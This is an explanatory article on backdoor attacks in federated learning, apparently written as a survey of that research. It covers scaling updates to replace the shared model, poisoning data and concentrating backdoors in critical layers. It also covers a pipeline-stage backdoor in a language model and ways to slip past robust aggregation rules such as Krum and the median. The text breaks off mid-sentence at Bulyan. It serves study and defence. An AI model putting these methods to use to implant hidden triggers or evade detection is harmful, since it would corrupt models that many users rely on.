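# Backdoors in federated learning by attackers who control only part of the model

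## Federated learning, backdoors and three kinds of partial control

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold and do not hand over. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records, and a central server combines the changes they make. Google researchers coined the term in 2016, and Google has used the method for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, Gboard. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri, and that other groups have built versions for hospital records and for fraud detection across banks.

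In federated learning, the server accepts contributions it cannot check from parties it may not know, so a dishonest contributor can implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The attacker controls only part of the training process, and most of the research since 2018 is about how small that part can be.

### One round of training

Each device or organisation that trains the model is a participant, which most papers call a "client". According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), training across phones may involve a million to ten billion participants, of which the server picks 50 to 5,000 at a time. Training across organisations usually involves 2 to 100 participants in total.

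Training proceeds in rounds, typically 500 to 10,000 of them for phones. A round goes like this:

1. The server picks some participants at random and sends them the current shared model, which is a long list of numbers called weights.
2. Each of them trains the model on its own data for a short while and ends up with slightly different weights.
3. Each subtracts the weights it received from the weights it now has, and sends back the difference. That difference is its update.
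4. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the shared model, and starts again.

This rule, federated averaging, comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). Averaging the weights of separately trained networks often doesn't produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognising networks on separate samples of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the first step gives everybody the same starting point.

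Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the rule as

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

Here $G^t$ and $G^{t+1}$ are the shared model at the start and end of round $t$. $L_i^{t+1}$ is participant $i$'s model after training, so the bracket holds that participant's update. The server picked $m$ of the $n$ participants for this round. Its learning rate, $\eta$ (eta), sets how far the shared model moves. If $\eta = n/m$, the fraction in front of the sum becomes $1/m$ and the server adds the plain average of the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a smaller $\eta$ in their image experiments, with $n = 100$, $m = 10$ and $\eta = 1$, so the server scaled each update to a hundredth of its size before adding it to the shared model.

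The original version also gives more weight to participants with more training examples, which is sensible when everyone is honest. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that a dishonest participant can gain influence by lying about how much data it has.

### What the server cannot see

The data are uneven, or "non-IID", meaning that they differ in kind from one participant to another. A phone holds what one person types and photographs, which is not a fair sample of what everybody does, and some people use their phones far more than others. Much of the reason for using federated learning is to train on this text and these pictures, which no public collection contains. Uneven data also make honest updates differ from each other, sometimes by a lot, so a server that rejected every unusual update would reject those from speakers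 of a rare dialect along with the attacker's.

The server also cannot inspect the training data, because federated learning is designed to keep that data from it. It receives only updates, but these can also reveal what users typed. A next-word model usually has at least one weight per vocabulary word that changes only if the user typed that word, so the non-zero entries of an update show which words the user typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) raised this problem in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* and proposed secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server.

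Suppose three participants, Ann, Bob and Cem, hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9, and all sums wrap around at 100. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to their own number and the other subtracts from theirs. Say the secret is 30 for Ann and Bob, 12 for Ann and Cem, and 41 for Bob and Cem.

- Ann sends 5 + 30 + 12 = 47.
- Bob sends 7 − 30 + 41 = 18.
- Cem sends 9 − 12 − 41 = −44, which wraps around to 56.

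The server adds 47, 18 and 56, gets 121, and wraps it to 21, which is 5 + 7 + 9. The secrets cancel, and the server can't learn anything about a participant's number from any single message. The full protocol also handles phones that drop out halfway. Later versions pair each participant with only some of the others, which, according to *DisAgg* (2026), reduces the server's workload considerably for large groups.

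If Cem cheats by entering 60 instead of the honest number, 9, Cem's message becomes 7 and the server's total becomes 72. The server can't tell from the three messages that anyone cheated, let alone who. Bonawitz and colleagues assumed that users follow the protocol honestly, because they were defending users against a prying server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that secure aggregation makes a backdoor attack easier, because the server can neither spot an abnormal update nor trace it to its sender. The server can still test the shared model after the round, but by then the model already includes the update.

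Google has recently moved some of its federated training from phones to its own servers. In its older Gboard system, phones did the training, and secure aggregation or a successor called Willow protected what they sent. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data, and Google's servers train on it inside trusted execution environments, hardware that isolates a running program and lets outsiders verify which program it is. The operator still cannot read the data. Google has used this system for models of up to 10 million weights. The change should matter a good deal to attackers, because a hijacked phone could still upload false data but would no longer do the training, and so could not submit weights of the attacker's choosing. Most published attacks assume that phones do the training.

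### Backdoors, and attacks that merely spoil the model

In the running example of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the participants train a model to sort small photographs into ten classes, including cars and birds. The attacker wants the model to label green cars as birds and everything else correctly. The green paint is the trigger, the feature of an input that sets off the backdoor. The attacker needs high main-task accuracy, which is the share of ordinary photographs that the model labels correctly. The attacker also needs a high attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, here the share of green cars that it labels as birds.

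Success rates need to be measured carefully. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) counts only test inputs that do not already belong to the attacker's target class, and a 2018 experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues shows why. They also tried a trigger made of a few altered pixels, which an attacker can paste onto any image. An older attack, which only tampered with training data, failed completely on this task but still scored 10%, because a tenth of the images were already birds, the target class. The size of the test matters too. The image collection contained only 30 green cars. The attacker trained on 27 of them, and the researchers measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the other three, so a score near 100% on that test is strong evidence only about those three photographs.

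To use a pixel-pattern backdoor, someone must edit the image before it reaches the model, but an image of a green car can trigger a backdoor without being edited. Similarly, a backdoored keyboard could suggest a brand of car whenever anyone types "like driving", with no further effort from the attacker.

An untargeted attack lowers a model's accuracy on arbitrary inputs, so an ordinary test of main-task accuracy can detect it, whereas a good backdoor leaves that accuracy unchanged. Researchers disagree somewhat about which is the bigger worry. *CARVY-FL* (2026) takes backdoors as its main threat because they can succeed without much harm to normal performance. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) treats untargeted attacks as more relevant to deployed systems because they affect a large population of users and can also go unnoticed for a long time. It found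 that simple defences hold up well against untargeted attacks, but this may not carry over to backdoors, which its experiments did not cover. An attacker who wants to change what the model does with green cars has to outweigh only the participants who have pictures of green cars, while ruining the model's general accuracy requires outweighing the honest participants on the inputs they are all training on.

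### Three kinds of partial control

In papers on backdoors, "the attacker controls one per cent" can mean one per cent of the participants, of the updates in a round, or of the weights. These situations have little in common, and a toy example helps to distinguish them. Ten participants together train a model with twelve weights, arranged in four layers of three.

An attacker can supply a small share of the updates and still change every weight. In the toy case, the attacker is one of ten participants. Like the others, it sends twelve numbers, and it can set all twelve freely, but averaging divides each by ten. If the other nine updates roughly cancel out, the attacker has to send 2.0 to raise a weight by 0.2. Doing this for the whole model at once, so that the average becomes the attacker's own model, is called model replacement. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a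 single malicious update could alter all 2.7 million of the model's weights.

The dilution is far greater at the scale of a real keyboard. Daly and colleagues report a training run on the older Gboard system with 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each, drawn from 35.5 million available phones. If an attacker had hijacked 1,000 of those phones and they took part as often as the rest, they would have contributed about 550 updates over the whole run, or one every five or six rounds. Each would have been one of 6,500 updates in its round.

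Lian and colleagues stress that the share of participants an attacker owns is separate from the number of malicious updates it delivers, and that most studies report only the share. If an attacker owns 10 of 100 participants and the server picks ten at random each round, the attacker delivers one update per round on average and none in about a third of the rounds. Some experiments instead include every malicious participant in every round, which makes the attack look more reliable than it would be under random selection.

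Another kind of attacker changes only a few layers or a few coordinates (single weights, seen as entries in one long list). In the toy case, the dishonest participant still sends twelve numbers, but only two carry the attack and the other ten come from normal training. The attacker could alter all twelve, but a backdoor may not need that many, and a smaller change is harder to notice. Suppose the attack alters one weight in a hundred, each by the amount that an honest update typically changes a weight. The altered part then has a tenth of the length of the honest update, because length grows with the square root of the number of entries.

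Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, showed that a backdoor can be concentrated in a single layer. They trained a clean five-layer network, trained a copy of it on backdoored data, and swapped layers between the two. When they replaced the backdoored network's layers with clean ones, one at a time, only one replacement stopped the backdoor from working. Copying that layer's weights into the clean network was enough to transfer the backdoor. They call such layers backdoor-critical and found small sets of them in larger networks too. Similarly, the attack in Fang and Chen's *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) directly edits a small proportion of the weights. The defense in *FedSurrogate* (2026) also relies on this concentration, replacing only the critical layers of a suspect participant's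 model and keeping the rest.

An attacker who changes only a few weights must still supply updates. Zhuang and colleagues gave their attacker control of 10 of the 100 participants, so it was limited in both the weights it changed and the participants it controlled. Their result does not separate the effects of these two limits.

In the remaining case, the attacker holds only one segment of the model. In the toy case it holds one layer, three of the twelve weights, and can neither read nor change the other nine during training. Nobody else trains its three weights, so averaging doesn't dilute its changes. This arrangement is used when a model is too big or too costly for one machine, so several machines each hold a pipeline stage, a block of consecutive layers. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, split a language model with a billion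 weights into four stages of four layers and gave the attacker the second. During training, the attacker saw neither the users' text nor the model's answers, only the intermediate numbers passed between stages. They assumed that it also had a copy of the public model from which training started and knew which layers were its own.

This belongs to the same subject as federated learning because the attacker must also make the finished model misbehave while controlling only part of it. It does not strictly meet Avent and colleagues' definition of federated learning, since it doesn't require an averaging server and the data need not stay with their owners.

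### The usual attacker

A threat model describes what the attacker can and cannot do. Most of the field still uses roughly the one that Bagdasaryan and colleagues set out in 2018. The attacker fully controls its own participants. It chooses their training data, decides how they train, may edit the resulting weights by hand before sending them, and can change all this from round to round. It does not control how the server combines updates or influence how honest participants train. As *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) puts it, the attacker only has to return an update of the correct shape. Once the model is in use, the attacker can only give it inputs, as any user can. Similarly, when the model is split into pipeline stages, the attacker fully controls its own stage and none of the others.

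Threat models that share a label can still differ in what they let the attacker do and know. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes its threat model as "realistic and widely adopted", but its attacker can only tamper with data, must follow the prescribed training, and does not know which defence the server runs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues let their attacker edit weights freely and assumed it knows the defence. A defence that stops the weaker attacker may well fail against the stronger one, so success rates from the two settings are not comparable.

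Papers also differ on how many participants the attacker may control, whether by registering fake ones or hijacking real ones. Zhuang and colleagues allow anything below half, because existing defences can hardly cope beyond that. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that such numbers are unrealistic at scale. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the participants would need 250 million phones. Among banks or hospitals, they think hand-edited updates are unlikely because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. The objection is strong against attacks that need a quarter of the participants, but in the simplest attack of 2018 the attacker controlled a single participant, which the server picked once.

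## 2018: one participant replaces the shared model

Averaging appears to protect against backdoors, because if one participant in a hundred sends a poisoned update, the server mixes it with the honest ones, which should dilute it. The attacks known before 2018 were consistent with this. *AUROR*, a 2016 paper on training shared among many users, reported a 99% success rate at making models misread chosen handwritten digits and traffic signs, but the attacker had to poison a tenth of all the training data. An attacker is unlikely to control that large a share when the training data is what a billion people type.

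In July 2018 Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a single participant, picked by the server only once, could put a working backdoor into the shared model. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues independently described a similar attack that November in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018). Both attacks work because averaging weakens a poisoned update only by a fixed factor, and federated averaging doesn't stop a participant from multiplying its update by that factor before sending it.

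### Why poisoned data alone mostly failed

In the older attack, a dishonest participant mislabels some of its pictures (green cars as birds, say), trains as the server instructs, and sends the result. Its own copy of the model learns the backdoor, but in the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server shrank each update to a hundredth of its size, so a poisoned update moved the shared model only 1% of the way towards the attacker's copy. An attacker who controls one of the 100 participants takes part in about one round in ten. Over 100 rounds, ten such updates would cover less than 10% of the distance, and the honest participants' updates would reduce that further by pulling the model back.

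Adding more poisoned data doesn't help the attacker much. Bhagoji and colleagues gave one participant out of ten 1,000 mislabelled copies of a single image and found no effect on the shared model. They cite earlier work in which around 50 poisoned examples were enough to corrupt a network trained in one place. The likely reason is that local training stops changing the weights once the local copy of the model confidently gives the wrong label, so further copies of the image add almost nothing to the update.

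Averaging was the obstacle to introducing the backdoor through poisoned data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that in an older form of distributed training, where the server applies each participant's update directly, the same data introduces the backdoor immediately. Averaging also offers little protection when there are few participants. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) reports that one fake participant alongside ten honest ones could make a digit recogniser misread the digit 1 with a 35.9% success rate, which rose to 96.2% with two. However, two out of twelve would be a very large share of a phone keyboard's users.

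### Solving the averaging formula for the attacker's update

Suppose the attacker is participant $m$ and has trained a model $X$ that does the main task well and also contains the backdoor. It wants the next shared model to be $X$. Putting $X$ on the left of the averaging formula gives

$$X = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

The attacker controls only one thing in this equation, its own submission $L_m^{t+1}$. Solving for the update it has to send gives

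$$L_m^{t+1} - G^t = \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^t\right) - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

The first term on the right is the update the attacker would have sent anyway, multiplied by $n/\eta$. The second subtracts everybody else's updates, which the attacker cannot see. Bagdasaryan and colleagues simply drop it. Their argument is that once the shared model has nearly converged, it has already learned what the participants have in common. What is left in the honest updates is mostly the quirks of individual people's data, and these pull in different directions and nearly cancel. That leaves

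$$L_m^{t+1} - G^t \approx \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^t\right)$$

The image experiments use $n = 100$ and $\eta = 1$. If one weight is 0.50 in the shared model and 0.70 in the attacker's, the ordinary update for that weight is 0.20. The server divides the update by 100, so the weight moves to 0.502, only 1% of the way to the attacker's value. If the attacker multiplies the update by 100 and sends 20, the server's division brings it back to 0.20 and the weight moves to 0.70. The same happens to every other weight, so the shared model becomes the attacker's model. Multiplying by 50 would move each weight halfway to the attacker's value.

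Dropping the honest updates has a cost, and putting the scaled update back into the formula shows how large it is:

$$G^{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

So the server ends up with the attacker's model plus one round of honest progress. This hardly matters with the image settings, because nine honest updates at a hundredth each add up to at most 9% of one typical honest update, even if all nine agree. It matters much more when the server uses something close to a plain average over many participants. The honest contribution is then nearly a full average honest update, and the attack depends on the honest updates cancelling out or at least being small.

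*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) found that the deviations did not cancel in its experiments, so it treated the multiplier as a number to tune, anywhere between 1 and the number of participants. It also found that the attack needed a higher multiplier when the participants' data were more alike, presumably because participants with similar data push the model in similar directions, which gives the attacker more to overcome.

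*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) had already used this algebra to prove that if a server combines contributions by any fixed weighted sum, a single dishonest participant can force any result. The proof uses the full formula, with the other contributions subtracted, because it assumes an attacker who knows what everyone else sends. The paper addresses sabotage that stops training from working. Bagdasaryan and colleagues removed the need to see the other updates and gave the attacker a reason to want training to succeed.

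An attacker may not know $n$ or $\eta$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the attacker can start with a small scaling factor, raise it each round and test the shared model for the backdoor each time. The factor doesn't need to be exact. On their word-prediction task, factors below the 100 needed for full replacement still gave the backdoor high success rates, and factors well above 100 did not ruin the model.

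### One update, picked once

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on two tasks. For the image task, they used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Besides the green cars, they tested cars with racing stripes (21 images in the collection) and cars in front of a vertically striped wall (12 images). They gave the pictures with these features only to the attacker.

The other task is predicting the next word, as a phone keyboard does. The researchers took a month of posts by 83,293 Reddit users, treated each user as a participant, and trained a model with 10 million weights, picking 100 users per round. The attacker wants the model to finish a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The server's rate $\eta$ was 800, which makes $n/\eta$ about 104, so the researchers again used a multiplier of 100.

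The attacker trains its local model differently from the other participants. For images, it mixes trigger images into batches of ordinary ones to keep $X$ good at the main task, and it trains slowly to keep $X$ close to the current shared model. For word prediction, it places the trigger sentence after many different passages of ordinary text and trains only on the sentence's last word, which leaves the rest of the model's behavior nearly unchanged.

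In the main experiment, the server picked one malicious participant in a single round, and the researchers tracked the model for the next 95 rounds. The attack success rate immediately jumped to almost 100%, then declined gradually. Main-task accuracy did not suffer. An attacker who only poisoned the training data, also in a single round, failed to introduce the backdoor.

One update could also carry several backdoors. When an update contained backdoors for all ten trigger sentences, the shared model reached at least 90% backdoor accuracy on each, and its main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The pixel-pattern trigger also worked, but the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images for training, because with fewer the model classified nearly everything as a bird.

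An attacker with more participants gets picked more often, so the researchers also measured the average success rate over 100 rounds for different shares of malicious participants. On the images, 1% of participants with model replacement did as well as 20% with poisoned data. On the Reddit task, 0.01% of participants, about eight people, reached an average of 50%. (For comparison, the model predicts ordinary next words correctly only about a fifth of the time.)

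The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many participants data poisoning would have needed to reach the same 50%. One version of its introduction gives 400, another gives 4,000, and the results section gives 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,080. Even the lowest figure is fifty times as many as eight.

When 100 of 83,293 users are picked per round, eight malicious users will supply about one update in 100 rounds. A data-poisoning attacker controlling 2.5% of users supplies two or three per round, or roughly 250 over the same period. One update multiplied by 100 therefore had about the same effect as a couple of hundred ordinary data-poisoning updates, which is roughly consistent with the formula.

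### Why the word-prediction backdoors lasted

After the attack, only honest participants train the model, mostly on data where the inputs that trigger the backdoor are correctly labeled or absent. How fast the backdoor fades depends on how often their training changes the weights that encode it.

In the next-word model, 94% of the weights are word embeddings, which are lists of numbers, one list for each of the 50,000 words in the dictionary. A participant changes a word's embedding only if that word occurs in the participant's own text. Few Reddit users write about Astoria in a given month, so if the attacker has adjusted the numbers for "Astoria", they may stay where the attacker left them for a long time. (Later attacks look for rarely changed weights on purpose. Here it was a side effect of how language models store words.)

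The exceptions fit this explanation fairly well. The backdoor that completes "like driving" with "Jeep" was among the weakest, and the researchers suspect that honest users write "like driving" often enough to overwrite it. Backdoors that used sentences with an unusual beginning and a common last word worked best. Even the "Jeep" backdoor remained effective for more than 20 rounds after a single update.

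The image model has no such rarely updated part. The success rate of its backdoors dropped soon after the attack, then rose again with no further help from the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker training in small steps, which produces a backdoored model very close to the old shared model. Most of the models around it don't have the backdoor, so the first honest rounds, which take bigger steps, move the shared model away from the backdoored one. Since the attack has already moved the model in the backdoor's direction, later training often settles on another model that also has it. The green-car backdoor faded sooner than the striped-wall one, perhaps because honest participants' pictures are more like green cars.

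These experiments cover 95 rounds, while the keyboard run that Daly and colleagues described lasted 3,000. The experiments therefore show that a single update can leave a backdoor in place for a while, but not that the backdoor would survive to the end of a long training run.

### Bhagoji and colleagues: a sandal and nine honest participants

The attack by Bhagoji and colleagues has a narrower target. The attacker wants the model to label one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker but still label other sandals correctly. The chosen picture itself serves as the trigger. The pictures come from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 small greyscale images of clothes and shoes. Ten participants, one of them malicious, hold equal, evenly mixed shares of the images, and the server includes all ten participants in every round.

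The malicious participant trains on the wrong label and multiplies its update by ten, which cancels the division by ten in the average. The shared model gave the sandal the wrong label with 63% confidence in round 2, 93% in round 3 and 99% in round 4. It then learned the rest of the task well.

Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they attacked from the start of training, when the honest updates are large and don't cancel out. Their basic attacker still ignored the other updates, and that was good enough. A more careful attacker assumed that the honest participants would change the model roughly as they had in the previous round, and allowed for this during its own training. This raised the confidence in round 2 from 63% to 82%, but by round 4 the difference had almost disappeared.

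The second task was to predict from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attack again succeeded on its chosen example, but main-task accuracy fell from 84.8% to about 80%, a drop that someone would notice. A version that also trained on ordinary data kept accuracy at 84%, and the model had about 70% confidence in the wrong answer. When the attacker tried to make the model mislabel ten clothing pictures instead of one, the basic attack worked but reduced the model's general accuracy.

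### The dispute over boosting and forgetting

The two groups knew of each other's work and disagreed about it. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote that replacing the model by multiplying the whole update "is ineffective when the model has not converged". In the 2019 version of their paper, they present this as the main difference between the two attacks, because theirs works when the model is far from convergence.

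Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that model replacement works in any round, but works better in later rounds than in early ones. They tested this by inserting the Astoria backdoor at different points of a 10,000-round run. It disappeared quickly when inserted in the very early rounds, but tended to stay when inserted after about round 1,000. In the early rounds, the honest participants are all teaching the model the same common words, so their updates add up to a large change that overwrites the attacker's weights.

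The two positions are closer than they sound, because both groups agree that an early backdoor has to withstand a lot of honest training. The sandal attacker deals with this by attacking in every round, which it can do because there are only ten participants and the server always includes it. That experiment therefore can't show whether the backdoor would last without the attacker. Bhagoji and colleagues also ran a version with 100 participants, a tenth of them picked each round. The backdoor was missing in some of the rounds where only honest participants contributed. It was present at the end of training, but the attacker had had several chances to put it back. So an attacker does seem able to insert a backdoor "far from convergence", but that is little evidence that the backdoor will last.

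The two groups also disagreed about how much of the update to multiply. Bhagoji and colleagues found that multiplying an update from ordinary training on poisoned data hurt the shared model, because this multiplies the whole update and not just the malicious part, so they preferred to multiply only the part that comes from training for the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues multiplied the whole update and saw no loss of main-task accuracy.

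The formula suggests why both could be right. If the honest updates are small, a fully scaled update leaves the server with $X$, so the shared model will be about as good as $X$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues started from a nearly finished model and trained $X$ gently, with plenty of ordinary data. An $X$ trained early and on one participant's data is a much worse model, so replacing the shared model with it does harm. This explanation is an inference, though, because the papers used different data, networks and numbers of participants, and neither isolated this effect.

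### Would the server notice?

An update scaled to a hundred times its natural size should stand out. Bhagoji and colleagues found that a server could catch their basic attack in every round by testing each update on held-out data and measuring its distance from the others. Standard federated learning includes neither check, and secure aggregation makes both impossible, so the attacker can scale its update as much as it needs to without disguising it.

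To get past a server that inspects updates, both groups trained the attacker's model to resemble an honest participant's as well as to learn the backdoor. The resulting updates passed most of the checks they tried.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. The paper considers it more realistic for malicious participants to send backdoored updates over many rounds, but warns that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had partly answered this criticism by pointing out that some services keep training their models for as long as people use them, so an attacker can wait years for the server to pick one of its phones after the model has converged.

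When the server takes a plain average, an attacker who wants to replace the shared model must multiply its update to make up for the averaging. In a round of 6,500 phones, like those in the Gboard run, the multiplier is 6,500 however long the attacker waits. Norm clipping would shrink the multiplied update back to the fixed limit before the server averaged it.

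## 2018–2022: why outlier-resistant averaging leaves room in large models

The median and some other ways of combining numbers barely change when one value is extreme, unlike the plain average that model replacement exploits. From 2017 on, researchers adapted these methods for training in which some participants may send anything. The papers call such participants "Byzantine", after a puzzle about generals who cannot trust each other's messages.

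Outlier-resistant averaging rules stop the 2018 attacks that scaled up malicious updates a hundredfold. However, honest updates also differ from each other, and in a model with millions of weights, small differences in each weight add up to a large distance. An attacker can shift its update by a similar distance without it being treated as an outlier. The rules also require the server to see each update separately, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

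### Krum and Multi-Krum

Suppose seven participants each report a change to one weight. Five are honest and report 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, which average 5.2. The other two are malicious and both report 40, which raises the average to 15.1.

Blanchard and colleagues showed that two cooperating attackers can defeat an obvious fix, which is to use whichever reported value has the smallest total squared distance to all the others. In the example, one attacker reports 100 and the other 21, which makes the average of all seven values exactly 21. The average of a set of values is the number with the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server picks 21.

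Their own rule, Krum, leaves distant values out of the comparison. If up to $f$ of $n$ participants may be malicious, the server does this:

1. For each update, it finds the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to it (three in the example).
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours, which gives the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards all the rest.

The value 4 is chosen because it has the lowest score, 9, while the attacker's 21 scores 625. The squared distance between two whole updates is the sum of their squared differences on every weight.

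A malicious update can still be selected, but only if its score is no higher than any honest update's. Each honest update leaves $f+1$ others off its list of neighbours. At most $f$ of those are malicious, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as far away as every neighbour on the list. The distances between honest updates therefore limit every honest update's score, and so also the score of any malicious update that is selected.

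The theorem covers training in which each participant sends a gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $d$ the number of weights, and $\sigma$ (sigma) the standard deviation of the honest noise on each weight. If $2f+2<n$ and

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|$$

then Krum's choice points, on average, in a direction that reduces the error. The factor $\eta(n,f)$ grows with the number of participants. The proof also assumes that honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution, which excludes uneven data.

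With 51 participants, 12 of them malicious, $\eta$ is about 23.5. The noise in one honest gradient has a length of about $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, so the condition requires the true gradient to be more than 23 times as long as the noise. Larger training batches reduce the noise, but the true gradient also shrinks as the model improves. Blanchard and colleagues therefore guarantee only that training reaches a region where the gradient is too small to meet the condition.

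Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so it discards fewer honest updates than Krum. In the example with two 40s, $m=5$ recovers the honest average of 5.2. Blanchard and colleagues proved a result for a slower version, which reruns Krum after removing each winner, but left the one-pass version as an open problem. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) proves a worst-case bound for it. With 51 participants, 12 of them malicious, and $m=39$, the paper's formulas put the worst-case distance between Multi-Krum's result and the honest average at 1.3 to 2.3 times the typical distance between an honest update and that average. No rule can guarantee less than two-thirds of that typical distance in this setting.

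### The median and the trimmed mean

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the reported values for a weight and takes the middle one, which is 6 for the values 2, 4, 5, 6, 9, 40 and 40. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of values from each end and averages the rest. Dropping two from each end leaves 5, 6 and 9, which average 6.7. Neither result would change if the attackers reported 40 million instead of 40.

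Suppose each of $n$ participants has $k$ training examples, and a share $\alpha$ (alpha) of participants is malicious. The error of the trimmed mean is then of the order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{k}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{kn}}$$

and the median adds a term of order $1/k$. The first term is the cost of having attackers, and the second is the usual error from limited data. For bowl-shaped problems with a single lowest point, no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $\alpha$, $k$ and $n$. The theorems assume that everyone's examples come from the same distribution, and that the server trims at least as large a share as the attackers make up.

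This formula leaves out the number of weights, which matters a lot for neural networks. The median's theorem in effect requires more participants than weights, and the trimmed mean's bound grows in proportion to the number of weights. Still, the rules can work where the theorems give no useful guarantee. In one of Yin and colleagues' experiments, 40 machines trained a simple digit recogniser, and 5% of them used wrong labels. Accuracy was 76.8% with plain averaging and 87.2% with the median, compared with 88.0% without an attack.

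All these theorems also concern only the model's error on honest participants' data, so they can hold for a model that contains a backdoor.

### Spending the whole distance on a few weights

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, pointed out that an update can be badly wrong on one weight and still be close to the other updates overall. The possible error on that weight grows with the square root of the number of weights.

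The standard version of ResNet18, a widely used image network, has about $d = 11$ million weights. If each honest update equals a common mean plus independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every weight, the difference between two honest updates has variance $2\sigma^2$ on each weight. The squared distance over all weights is then about $2d\sigma^2$, so the two updates lie about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}\approx 4{,}700\sigma$ apart.

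Now suppose the attacker sends the honest mean itself, with no noise. Only the honest participant's own noise separates the two, so their distance is $\sigma\sqrt{d}\approx 3{,}300\sigma$. The attacker can add another $d\sigma^2$ of squared distance before its update looks as remote as an honest one. If it spends all of this on $k$ weights, each can move by

$$s=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

| Weights altered | Shift on each |
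|---|---|
| 1 | 3,300σ |
| 100 | 330σ |
| 10,000 | 33σ |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3σ |
| all 11,000,000 | 1σ |

If the attacker shifts slightly less than this, its update has closer neighbours than any honest update, so Krum selects it and applies the shift in full. Multi-Krum dilutes the shift by averaging several updates. If one of 39 averaged updates is malicious, a shift of 3,300σ shrinks to 85σ, which is still very large for a single weight.

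The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the honest mean. Several colluding participants can estimate it by training honestly and averaging their results, but a lone attacker has only its own noisy update to start from. Under the ideal assumptions, the distances between honest updates are nearly identical, so a lone attacker can change its update very little before it is farther from the others than an honest update would be. Real distances vary more, and if the server has to tolerate distances 1% above the typical one, a lone attacker can shift one weight by about 665σ. Some weights are also noisier than others in practice, and the attacker's largest shift relative to the honest noise is on the least noisy weights.

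*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proved that no rule that outputs one received update whole, as Krum does, is resilient if different participants' updates can be corrupted at different weights. Every update may then contain a corrupted value, leaving the rule no clean update to choose.

A large shift in an arbitrary weight is more likely to ruin a model than to give it a backdoor, and El Mhamdi and colleagues used such a shift to reduce accuracy. However, backdoors confined to a few layers later got past Multi-Krum.

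*FedPerturb* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) tested a similarly concentrated attack, also meant only to ruin the model. Ten of 50 participants altered less than 0.5% of the weights in a ResNet18 with 2.7 million weights, and all participants had evenly mixed data. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 87% to 32% under Multi-Krum but stayed at 88% under the coordinate-wise median. This fits the calculation, since the median discards an extreme value on any one weight even if the rest of the update is ordinary.

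However, Multi-Krum withstood the attack on the other five networks tested. Part of ResNet18's weakness seems to come from its batch-normalisation layers, which store running statistics about the data they process. Including these statistics increased the length of a first-round update from about 20 to about 400, which leaves far more room for changes to the ordinary weights. But two of the five networks on which Multi-Krum withstood the attack also had such layers. The experiments show that a distance test can miss a destructive change to a few weights, but they don't show that it usually will.

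### Bulyan and what it costs

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a remedy, Bulyan, which combines a distance test with a separate check on each weight:

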